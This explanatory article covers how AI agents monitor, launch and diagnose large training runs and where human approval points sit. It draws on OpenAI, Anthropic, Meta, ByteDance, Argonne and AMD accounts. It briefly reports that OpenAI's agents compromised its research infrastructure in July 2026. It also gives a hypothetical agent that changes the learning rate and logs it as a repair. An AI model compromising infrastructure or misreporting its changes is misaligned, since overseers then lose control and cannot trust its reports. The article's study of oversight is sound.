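# AI research interns and human oversight of large training runs

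## What are an AI research intern and a large training run?

Companies that build large language models train them on clusters of many thousands of processors, and they now give AI agents a growing share of this work. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a job scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to a cluster's machines). Agents write research code, start experiments and watch training jobs. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", its name for a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. The biggest jobs on these clusters are large training runs, which each use much of a company's computing power for weeks or months.

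An agent with access to a job scheduler can already start a training job, and the command for a job on eight processors differs little from the command for a job on the whole cluster. A person still decides on the largest runs because a mistake in one wastes far more than a mistake in a small experiment. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the post that announced the intern, OpenAI writes that people set its research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Permission to start a job is also only one of several permissions that a company can give an agent or withhold from it.

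### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goal in a livestream in October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern. This is weak evidence of the model's ability, because it was one researcher's preference, voiced at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting, but it shows that the model was being compared to a junior colleague who works on what somebody else assigns.

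On 6 September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points to three qualifiers in this definition, and each matters for large runs.

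An AI research intern's tasks are well-defined, such as "Repeat this experiment with three different settings and plot the results", because someone can check the answer. Much research is more open-ended. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes work in which success is often unclear for some time and researchers have to backtrack or try unconventional approaches. Choosing which new ideas should go into the next large run looks much more like this open-ended work.

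A person directs the work, which can include intervening during a task as well as assigning it. In OpenAI's data for the six months before the September post, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

The definition refers to work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This measure of human labour is hard to apply to a large training run. Watching a two-month run might take only a few days of a person's attention in total, but that attention would be spread over hundreds of short moments, some of them at night, and the person would need to remember what happened three weeks earlier. The definition doesn't settle whether an agent that can finish a self-contained task of a few days could also do this.

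OpenAI's published figures also don't seem to establish the "few days" part. The longest tasks for which the text of the September post gives a figure take four to eight hours, which is one working day at most. The headline success rates in OpenAI's 18 November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also cover tasks of only up to eight hours.

Gear Live's main complaint is that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result, and that nobody outside the company can check the work. This seems fair. Altman's October 2025 phrase included no test for whether an "intern-level" assistant had arrived, and OpenAI published its definition in the same post as its claim to have met it. The measurements also have weaknesses, most of which OpenAI acknowledges. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the analysis left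 out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the company added another warning in November, that part of the rise in success since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. These problems don't make the claim false, but they support a modest reading of it, in which OpenAI's researchers hand agents real pieces of research and often get usable results, usually with some steering on the longer ones.

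OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says this more capable system would still work "under human supervision", so building it would not by itself settle who decides on a large training run. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the weekend of the intern announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

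### From small experiments to a large run

Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model receives text and other data, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that follows, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would give that token a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

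The loss is the number that this process tries to lower. For a stretch of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token $x_t$ after seeing the ones before it. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, the loss would be about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At one tenth it would be about 2.30. A related number, perplexity, is $e^L$, which comes to 2 and 10 in these two cases: the model predicts as well as if it were picking at random among two, or ten, equally likely tokens.

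In a healthy pre-training run, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Sometimes it jumps, and this loss spike may pass within minutes or ruin the run. The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and training state from which the run can restart. Going back to a checkpoint discards the computation done since it was saved.

An observer can learn a good deal about pre-training from the loss, but much less about the finished model. Late in 2026 Pachocki proposed comparing different companies' models by perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the proposal but objects that perplexity covers only pre-training and also depends on how each company cuts text into tokens and chooses its data. On the graph OpenAI released with the proposal, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together although almost three years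 separate them. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The graph may mislead, because OpenAI admits that it measured on a small amount of held-out data (text kept out of training), and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. But if thezvi is right, someone who watched only the loss would have missed most of what changed in those years.

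Reinforcement learning (RL) is the best known of the later stages. The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and receives a reward based on how well it does. The training program then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In many RL tasks the model uses tools and acts inside a software environment, so a run can go wrong because of the model's actions as well as because of numerical problems. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down the service that training used to run software in isolated containers, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause was a response to a security problem, which would not have shown up in the training curve.

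Most training jobs are much smaller than this. In OpenAI's description, researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and integrate the ideas that work into "a core training run". They run very many experiments for each core run, and many of these are small-scale tests meant to show whether a change will work in a large run. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, although the company notes that its supply of computing power had grown too.

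A failed large run can waste far more computing than a failed small test. Suppose, for illustration, that a small test uses one thousandth of a cluster for one day and a large run uses the whole cluster for sixty days. The large run then uses as much computing as 60,000 tests. If an agent botches one test in three, each failure wastes about a thousandth of a cluster-day, and someone can fix the script the next morning. No company would accept the same failure rate on large runs. An agent can also build up a record over thousands of small tests, but a company makes so few large runs that the agent's record on them would stay thin for years. The main evidence of how it would handle large runs is then its record on small jobs, which may not carry over.

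### Launching, monitoring and deciding

"Letting an agent run the training" can mean at least three things, and a company can grant them separately.

Launching a run means assembling the code, data and settings, requesting the machines, submitting the job and checking that it has started properly. Monitoring means watching the run, which includes reading the loss, noticing failed hardware and telling someone when a number looks wrong. A monitor needs access to the run's records but no power to change anything. Deciding means choosing to change the run, stop it or scale it up, for instance by turning a successful test into a job a hundred times larger.

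A company could let an agent launch any job below a certain size and monitor every job on the cluster, but not let it make any decisions. Or it could require approval points only for large runs. An approval point is a moment when a run cannot start, change or continue without a person's decision. According to OpenAI's September 2026 account, people make the decisions to scale and pause.

Skill at one of these jobs does not imply skill at another. OpenAI's November update reported that agents working on their own succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, uses the higher figure, which still means about one failure in five. Both figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and the "training runs" they cover can be small tests or runs that fill the cluster. The figures measure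 how often agents succeed, not what they are permitted to do, so an agent may be allowed to launch a job and still fail about two times in three.

The boundary between monitoring a training run and making decisions about it can be unclear. Suppose a machine fails overnight while an agent is monitoring the run. The agent restarts the run from the last checkpoint with the same settings, and it continues as people had planned. An hour later the loss spikes. The agent goes back to a checkpoint again, but this time it also lowers the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. The agent logs both actions as repairs, but lowering the learning rate changes the plan, and the consequences may only show weeks later.

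An agent that monitors a training run also influences decisions that formally belong to someone else. A research lead may have the authority to stop the run, but if they read the agent's four-line summary each morning and never open the graphs, they will know to stop it only when the agent mentions a problem.

### Epoch AI's task list and rating scale

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a more systematic way to classify these jobs. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs by their tasks. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. Its closest entry to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe many other jobs.

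Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post, instead compiled more than sixty tasks from earlier literature and their own brainstorming. They split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. The tasks fall into six categories, which OpenAI glosses roughly as follows:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources
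- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the serving of models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Each task also has an autonomy rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The right-hand column below illustrates the scale with examples of watching a training run. These examples do not come from Epoch AI.

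| Rating | Meaning on Epoch AI's scale | What it might look like for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | A person reads every graph |
| 1 | Marginal help that does not change how the work happens | A person asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2 | Useful speed-ups on parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts a script that plots the loss, and a person checks it |
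| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls | An agent investigates a spike on request and lists possible causes |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | An agent watches all night and proposes a restart, which a person approves |
| 5 | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent watches, diagnoses and restarts without asking |

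Launching falls under Run, which covers the execution of training runs, although preparing a launch also draws on Build. Run has separate subcategories for monitoring, keeping the cluster's hardware healthy, and keeping the service to users reliable. Epoch AI defines monitoring as watching runs in flight, catching problems as they emerge, and restoring the run "to a healthy trajectory". Restoring a run can mean altering it, so monitoring involves some deciding. Most of the remaining authority to decide falls under Decide, which includes questions of what to continue and where to put the computers. Epoch AI treats whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe (a method for the stages after pre-training) as a matter of "taste", and it divided such tasks more finely because people disagree about them.

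For large runs, the step from 4 to 5 matters most because it removes the person's approval. Here the scale conflates what an agent can do with what a company allows it to do. A company might keep monitoring at 4 by policy even though its agents could manage at 5, or let agents work at 5 on something they do badly. Epoch AI also calls the ratings "quite subjective", and the newsletter edition of its post adds that the post gives its authors' views, not necessarily those of the organisation.

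OpenAI has since used the six categories to sort its own agents' output. Between January and August 2026, output grew in every category, notably in monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens agents produced. This is consistent with the company's statement that people make the large decisions, but it is weak evidence, because an agent can write thousands of tokens while monitoring a run and needs only a few to stop one.

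## What do people do while a large model is being trained?

People make a few big decisions and many small repairs between the proposal for a large model and the end of its pre-training. Ordinary software with no language model has taken over most of the repairs. The most detailed public accounts come from Meta, ByteDance, several open projects and Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that trains models on a supercomputer. Most of these accounts describe runs that finished, so they probably make training look smoother than it is.

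### From the proposal to the launch

Nobody can try out a new design at full size first, so the team trains small models and extrapolates. Meta gives an unusually full account of this in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The company trained test models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its computing budgets for these tests ran from $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For each budget $C$, the team found the model that reached the lowest loss and noted the number of tokens $N^*$ it had trained on. It then fitted a power law:

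$$N^*(C) = A\,C^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.53,\quad A = 0.29.$$

The large run had a budget of $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations, 3,800 times as many as the biggest test used. Extrapolating the fit to that budget suggested a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens.

Extrapolating this far makes the result sensitive to small errors. With the constants as printed, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens. Raising the exponent by 0.008, to 0.538, increases the result by more than half, to the published 16.55 trillion, so Meta presumably used more digits than it printed. A somewhat wrong model size would raise the loss only slightly, though, because the loss changed less and less around the best size as compute budgets grew. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

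Meta also forecast benchmark scores, which the loss alone does not show. It fitted a line relating training compute to the model's loss on the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, was only slightly too low.

Teams choose settings such as the learning rate in a similar way. For the Ling models, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a search over many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the amount of data the model processes between updates). The developers ran the search on small models and fitted power laws to predict the best values for large ones.

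Small tests can also be misleading. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) recommends doing a short run that keeps raising the learning rate until training breaks down, then picking a value just below that point. Argonne did this for an 80-billion-parameter model and tried three optimizers, the procedures that turn each batch's errors into changes to the model. All three runs broke down within 14 steps. The optimizer with the safest-looking range of learning rates failed first, at step 5. Foreman attributes the failures to the limited precision of a 16-bit number format at that model's width, a problem that had not occurred with Argonne's 2- and 20-billion-parameter models.

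OpenAI tried to reduce this risk before GPT-4.5 with several large test runs, according to ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5*, a summary of the company's own talk about the project. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in remarks quoted in *GPT-4.5* that the company could not have trained the new model on exactly the software it had used for GPT-4. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that after GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people. The largest run yet is therefore likely to need the most human attention, because the team has the least experience at that scale.

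A forecast gives an expected result, but someone must still judge whether the small tests resemble the large run closely enough to commit the cluster to it. None of these accounts offers a formula for deciding whether to launch.

### The first hours

Even starting the program is difficult at this scale, because tens of thousands of processes loading the same files at once can overload a shared file system. Foreman's team copies the software to a few machines, which pass it on to others. This took about twelve and a half minutes for 4,096 machines.

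The initial loss is a useful check because anyone can calculate its expected value in advance. An untrained model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens should give each token a probability of about $1/V$, so the loss should start near $\ln V$. Argonne's models have a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, which gives 12.45. The loss started at 12.95 in one configuration, which is close enough, but at 1.07 in another, which is far too low for an untrained model.

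In *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026) traced the low value to an update to the training software. The program had stopped adding up the loss across twelve groups of processors, so it reported a twelfth of the true number. The training itself was correct, and the loss curve had a normal shape. The team noticed because it runs a 50-step test after every software update and requires the results to match the old ones bit for bit. A script can make this comparison if someone has kept a trustworthy earlier result.

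Many of the changes early in a run follow a schedule. Llama 3's learning rate rose from zero over the first 8,000 steps, and its batch size started at 4 million tokens and doubled twice, to 16 million. The team and its software watch the loss, the processors' speed and the gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the loss on the current batch is to changes in the model's weights. In Argonne's failed 80-billion-parameter runs, the gradient norm became infinite one step before the loss did, while the loss still looked flat. A person could not have reacted within one step, so only an automatic check could have used that warning.

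### When a machine fails

The processors in a large run, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), work in lockstep. They exchange results at every step, so one dead GPU or network link can stop thousands of others. The usual remedy follows a fixed order:

1. Software notices an error message, a failed health check or a machine that no longer responds.
2. It removes the faulty machine from the job.
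3. It brings in a spare.
4. Every machine loads the last checkpoint.
5. The run repeats the steps that it lost and carries on.

If one machine fails on average every $M$ hours, a job on $N$ machines will fail about every $M/N$ hours. *BLOOM* (2022), the report on an open model trained on 384 GPUs, records one or two GPU failures a week. Meta used up to 16,384 GPUs for Llama 3, about 43 times as many, and had roughly 54 unexpected interruptions a week. This is within the range expected from BLOOM's rate, although the chips were different and Meta's count includes software faults.

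Smaller projects also have hardware problems, but less often. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports them almost every week on 480 GPUs, and the team kept four spare machines ready. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that hardware was again the most common cause of interruptions, and that faulty GPUs were more likely because the cluster was new.

How much work a failure wastes depends on how often the program saves a checkpoint. Let $\delta$ be the time that a save takes, $M_c$ the average time between failures of the whole job, and $T$ the time between saves. Saving costs a fraction $\delta/T$ of the run. A failure destroys half an interval on average, which costs another $T/(2M_c)$. The total is smallest at

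$$T = \sqrt{2\,\delta M_c}.$$

Foreman measured a pause of about 24 seconds to save a model of 20 billion parameters. With a failure every three hours, the best interval between saves would be 12 minutes, and the run would lose nearly 7% of its time, not counting the restarts themselves. When the program copies the data to memory and writes it out in the background, the pause falls to 5.4 seconds and the loss to about 3%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that copies the training state to other machines' memory at every step, with an overhead of less than 0.9%.

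People did much more of this work by hand a few years ago. While Meta trained OPT-175B, an early open model, engineers paused the run after many failures, ran tests to find the bad machines, set them aside and resumed. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, count at least 35 manual restarts, and they estimate from the number of replaced machines that software restarted the run at least 70 more times. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI announced that it was releasing the full logbook, partly to show how much human effort the run had taken. An independent page of notes on the project, *OPT-175B*, estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

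| Run | GPUs | Period | Interruptions | Work by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 2 months | Over 100 machines replaced | At least 35 manual restarts |
| BLOOM | 384 | About 3.5 months | 1–2 GPU failures a week | Less than in comparable projects |
| Llama 3 405B | Up to 16,384 | 54 days of the run | 419 unexpected, 47 planned | Significant manual work 3 times |
| ByteDance's dense model | 9,600 | 3 months | 175 incidents | 20 deliberate changes; software resolved the other 155 |

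Only three of Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions needed significant manual work, so ordinary automation handled more than 99% of them. Meta attributes 58.7% of the 419 to GPUs, but one percentage in its table is wrong, and the table's counts give 268, or 64%. Wan and colleagues quote Meta as reporting a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that is the rate for all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, which is closer to one every four hours.

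*HLAT* (2024) reports a similar gain from automation on Amazon's chips. A run with automatic recovery was up 98.81% of the time, compared with 77.83% for an earlier experimental run without it. The two runs differed in other ways too, so automatic recovery may not explain the whole gap.

OpenAI's 79% success rate for agents that monitor training doesn't measure the same tasks as the Llama 3 figure. Still, an agent that only restarts failed jobs would add little to a run like Llama 3. To be useful, it would have to handle the problems that ordinary software could not resolve.

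### Hangs and wrong answers

A hang produces no error message. One process waits for data that never arrives and the others wait for that process, so the whole job stops making progress. Standard communication software may take 30 or 60 minutes to time out. Hangs made up about 10% of the 55,365 incidents that Wan and colleagues counted over three months across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes.

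The simplest detector is a timer that kills the job when it has printed nothing for too long. On the evening of 23 May 2026, an Argonne job completed step 37 and then stopped printing. The timer killed it exactly 30 minutes later. The software found no evidence of which machine was at fault, so it replaced the one that had run the first process and relaunched the job four seconds after the kill. The second attempt reached step 296 before its allotted time ran out. Nobody needed to be present for the restart, and the software did not identify the cause of the failure.

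ByteDance's system narrows the search by collecting a stack trace, a list of the functions currently running, from every process. Healthy processes usually show the same trace, so the system groups identical traces and looks for outliers. In one illustration, machines 12 to 15 differ from the rest and all belong to one pipeline, a group of machines that each hold a slice of the model. The system removes all four. In a real case it removed six machines, and several days of tests later showed that two of them had defective cores. ByteDance accepts removing some healthy machines because leaving thousands of GPUs idle would cost more.

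A symptom often has more than one possible cause. In ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, 21 of 26 hangs came from the infrastructure and five from the engineers' own code. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from the code. Replacing a machine doesn't fix a bug, so ByteDance's system tries several remedies in order. If a check clearly identifies a bad machine, the system removes it. If not, it tests the processors and network. If they pass, it treats the fault as temporary and tries the job again. If the job still fails, it goes back to an earlier version of the code.

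Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, immediately removing a machine solved 32.5% of failures, retrying solved 22.7%, and returning to earlier code solved 9.2%. The system can therefore often repair a run without a full diagnosis, and engineers can look for the cause while training continues.

Silent data corruption is the most troublesome hardware fault because the processor returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. The machines combine their results at every step, so one wrong value can reach the whole model. Wan and colleagues report that one such fault took more than eight hours of testing to locate, and that the chip maker's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of these faults.

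If its other methods fail, ByteDance's system searches for the faulty machine by replaying a reduced version of the job. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The system first divides them into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them by their remainder after division by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups. Two rounds are enough, but the method assumes that only one machine is at fault and that the fault recurs during the test.

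The system needed this search for only 1.2% of failures, but such faults are slow to resolve. Errors in which a value became "not a number", the computer's marker for an invalid result, took 71 minutes on average to resolve, compared with about a minute and a half for the common GPU error.

### Loss spikes

The remedies described so far are meant to restore the run exactly as it was. A loss spike may require changing the training itself, and people first have to work out whether the spike matters.

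Some spikes have a known and harmless cause. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, explains one kind. The common optimizer Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \text{size of update} \propto \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v_t}},$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. When the batch size goes up, the learning rate goes up with it, but $v_t$ still reflects the old gradients. The updates are too large until the average catches up. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the value used for OPT-175B and Ling, the average mostly covers the last 20 steps or so, so this kind of spike should pass quickly.

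The Ling developers divide loss spikes into narrow ones, which last a few steps and do little harm, and wide ones, which can push benchmark scores down towards random guessing. An engineer who sees the loss jump cannot yet know which kind it is. Returning to an earlier checkpoint immediately may discard useful training, but waiting may let the damage spread.

Google's engineers saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. According to *COPUS*, they went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that spikes typically come from an interaction between particular data and the optimizer's state at that moment, so a batch that triggers one does not necessarily contain bad data and may be harmless later. In other cases the data do seem to be at fault. Before training OPT-175B,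 Zhang and colleagues dropped parts of a large public dataset because those parts made the gradients of a 1.3-billion-parameter model more likely to spike.

A badly unstable run can require a lot of judgement, as the OPT-175B run did. When the loss diverged, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They looked for a checkpoint from which the signals inside the final layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. They also lowered the cap on the size of each gradient from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they switched to a simpler optimizer, saw progress stall, and switched back. Resetting one numerical setting helped the run recover from some divergences but not others.

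By 2025 the Ling developers had automated part of this work. Their software detects a spike, skips the affected update and randomly returns the data to later batches. If the spike persists, the software lowers the learning rate for the affected step. People had approved this change and set the conditions for it in advance.

Better preparation can also make such repairs less common. Meta saw few spikes in the Llama 3 run and never had to intervene to correct a divergence. BLOOM had a single spike, from which it quickly recovered, according to the project's own report. That report is a better source than Foreman's slides, which list "frequent loss spikes" for BLOOM.

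An automatic rule still depends on its threshold. ByteDance's monitor, for example, treats a fivefold rise in the loss or gradient norm as a sign of a fault, so a slow drift could do damage without reaching that level.

### Bugs that look like normal training

At Argonne, one model trained for more than 17,000 steps with a loss curve that looked reasonable, but its score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, stayed near 0.27, about the level of guessing. Foreman and colleagues found that part of the model had never changed during training.

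The program stored the model's parameters in a 16-bit format. Near the value 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.0078 apart. Some parameters started at exactly 1, and each update should have changed them by about 0.000016, so rounding erased every update. Other parameters started near 0.02, where the format can represent much finer steps, so they trained normally and the loss kept falling. Keeping the main copy of the parameters in a 32-bit format fixed the problem. The team recommends testing the model on benchmarks at regular intervals, because the loss did not reveal the problem.

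Other bugs appear only when a job is large. Argonne's first attempt at saving checkpoints in the background worked on small jobs, but on 512 or more machines the saved data competed with training traffic on the same network and made the job fail. During the GPT-4.5 run, a function in PyTorch, a widely used training library, occasionally added numbers incorrectly. According to Weights & Biases, the errors were silent and took extensive work to track down.

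Repair tools can also cause problems. ByteDance found that GPUs in one training run had slowed down because a diagnostic program had removed a limit on their clock speed.

Once engineers find a bug of this kind, they can usually write a test for it, but they still have to decide what to do with the partly trained model. The misreported loss at Argonne had done no damage, so the run could have continued. With the frozen parameters, the team had to decide whether the earlier training was worth keeping. They could not settle this by going back to an earlier checkpoint, because every checkpoint since the start contained the same error.

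### Deliberate changes and the end of the run

People also interrupt runs on purpose. Changes to code or data account for 17% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted. Over ten days, faults and engineers' changes split one job on 1,000 GPUs into 28 separate runs. During two large runs, better code raised hardware efficiency to 1.25 and 1.58 times its starting level. New code also brings bugs, and a feature for training on longer texts caused several failures when ByteDance first used it.

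ByteDance's software reduces how often such changes interrupt training. An urgent fix stops the run immediately, while a less urgent one waits for the next failure, or for 24 hours at most. Engineers still write the changes and decide to apply them.

When developers change the data during training, they have to judge what the model should be good at. While training Llama 3, Meta raised the share of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages, and reduced the share of data that it had come to regard as poor. The Ling developers raised the share of high-quality data several times and removed samples on which the loss would not fall. Such changes make the loss harder to interpret. Argonne's 2-billion-parameter model was trained on three successive data mixtures, and its loss dropped at both transitions. The loss may have dropped partly because the new text, which in the last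 stage was mathematics and code, was easier to predict.

Meta used clearer tests when it extended the length of text that Llama 3 could handle from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six stages. Before moving to the next stage, it checked that the model had fully recovered its performance on short texts and could find a planted sentence anywhere in a text of the new length. Software could apply these tests once people had chosen them.

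The end of a successful run is mostly planned. The learning rate falls on a schedule. Meta lowered it to zero at the end, then averaged several late checkpoints to make the final model. Plans can still change, and Argonne continued training its 2-billion-parameter model to 7.8 trillion tokens after reaching the original target of about 4.7 trillion.

Software can also detect some runs that cannot succeed. Argonne's launcher stops after two attempts that fail to complete a single step, because if the settings are at fault, more attempts would only use up the spare machines. It has no comparable rule for a run that works but gives disappointing results. The Salamandra team expected its 40-billion-parameter model to take about 215 days to train, long enough for better methods to appear elsewhere. Whether to finish such a run depends on what else the team could do with the computers, which the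 run's records don't show.

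## Which parts of a training run do AI agents handle today?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published cases of AI agents monitoring training jobs or diagnosing why jobs were failing. Agents also start many small training jobs. Neither company has described an agent launching one of its largest pre-training runs or deciding on its own to stop one. Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that build or sell the technology, and they rarely say how large the run was.

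### Monitoring and debugging

OpenAI's main example is the training of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it released in February 2026 for its coding agent, Codex. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes how the research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. The agent tracked patterns throughout training, proposed fixes, and built applications that let researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. This goes well beyond restarting failed jobs, which ordinary software already did for Llama 3.

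OpenAI doesn't give the number of processors, so it is hard to tell how large this run was. It doesn't name the stage of training either, but it writes that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the model's own training. A model has to be fairly far along before it can work as an agent, so those early versions probably worked on later stages such as RL. An older model may have monitored the pre-training. It is also unclear whether Codex could apply the fixes it proposed. OpenAI describes more direct control in serving users, where the new model resized GPU clusters as traffic surged, but adding too many GPUs there is easier to undo than a bad change in the middle of training.

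Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a more detailed case in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days.

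The large number of jobs probably made this easier. With thousands of similar jobs, an agent can change a setting in one, leave the others unchanged and see which crash. Most of these jobs must also have been small, since no cluster has room for tens of thousands of large runs. An engineer with a single large run has no similar jobs to compare it with, and must either interrupt the run for each test or use a smaller copy, where the fault may not appear. Argonne's problem with saving checkpoints in the background, for instance, appeared only on 512 or more machines.

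Anthropic presents the incident as an example of its most open-ended class of tasks. Claude's success rate on these tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another instance of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A wrong diagnosis could still count as a success if the user accepted it.

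At OpenAI, researchers seem to be asking their colleagues for less help with broken experiments. OpenAI found fewer new posts per day in one of its main internal support channels. Attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The company knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents probably answer many of them now, which would fit the growth between January and August in how much agents wrote while monitoring runs and giving technical help. The drop in questions doesn't show that the agents' answers are right, though.

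### How a diagnosing agent works

The chip maker AMD has published its method in much more detail than either company. Huang and Gu (2026), in *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale*, explain how a general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can investigate training jobs on AMD's GPUs. The agent can read a job's log and the training software's source code, and query a database that records the state of the GPUs, the network, the machines and the training on a single timeline. It follows written instructions on which measurements an experienced engineer would look up, how they would interpret them, and what they would check next. The user only has to type a few words, such as "triage job 7877".

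In one case, a job on 24 machines with 192 GPUs was running without errors but seemed slow, and the user asked why. The investigation went roughly like this:

1. The agent read the log and confirmed that training was still progressing, so the job had not hung.
2. It plotted the job's speed. Each GPU processed about 3,293 tokens per second until step 96, then only 2,620. The speed recovered at step 217 and fell again, to 2,520, from step 252. A bad setting would have slowed the job from the start, so the agent suspected the hardware or the network.
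3. It searched the database for something that changed at the same moments. Each change in speed matched a burst of data that a particular machine had to send again over the network. Twenty of the 24 machines had no such bursts at all.
4. It recommended leaving out four machines.
5. The user started a new job without them, which ran at 3,287 tokens per second.

The new job tested the diagnosis. It showed that the fault was somewhere among the four machines, but not that all four were bad.

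The user had to start this job because AMD runs the agent in a container, a sealed-off software environment from which it can't submit, cancel or change jobs. Huang and Gu write that they chose this setup so that a mistake by the agent could not affect running jobs. An agent can therefore help diagnose problems even if it can't launch jobs.

In another case, the agent found that an error message was wrong. After a job crashed, the software coordinating its machines reported that processes 8 and 10 had crashed because they had stopped sending heartbeats, the regular signals that show a process is running. But process 8 had logged that it finished step 71 and had then logged the notice of its own crash, which a crashed process could not have done. The software waits 900 seconds for a heartbeat before it treats a process as crashed, so the heartbeats must have stopped arriving 15 minutes before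 the job ended. The agent checked the database and found that the GPUs on both processes' machines had drawn about 900 watts throughout those 15 minutes, as had those on a neighbouring machine not named in the error message. All of them had been training normally until the software shut the job down.

An automatic rule that acted on the error message would have replaced two healthy machines and left the fault in place. An agent could add to companies' existing recovery software by handling problems like this one. However, this agent had the benefit of the database, which AMD's engineers had built because they had struggled with these crashes before.

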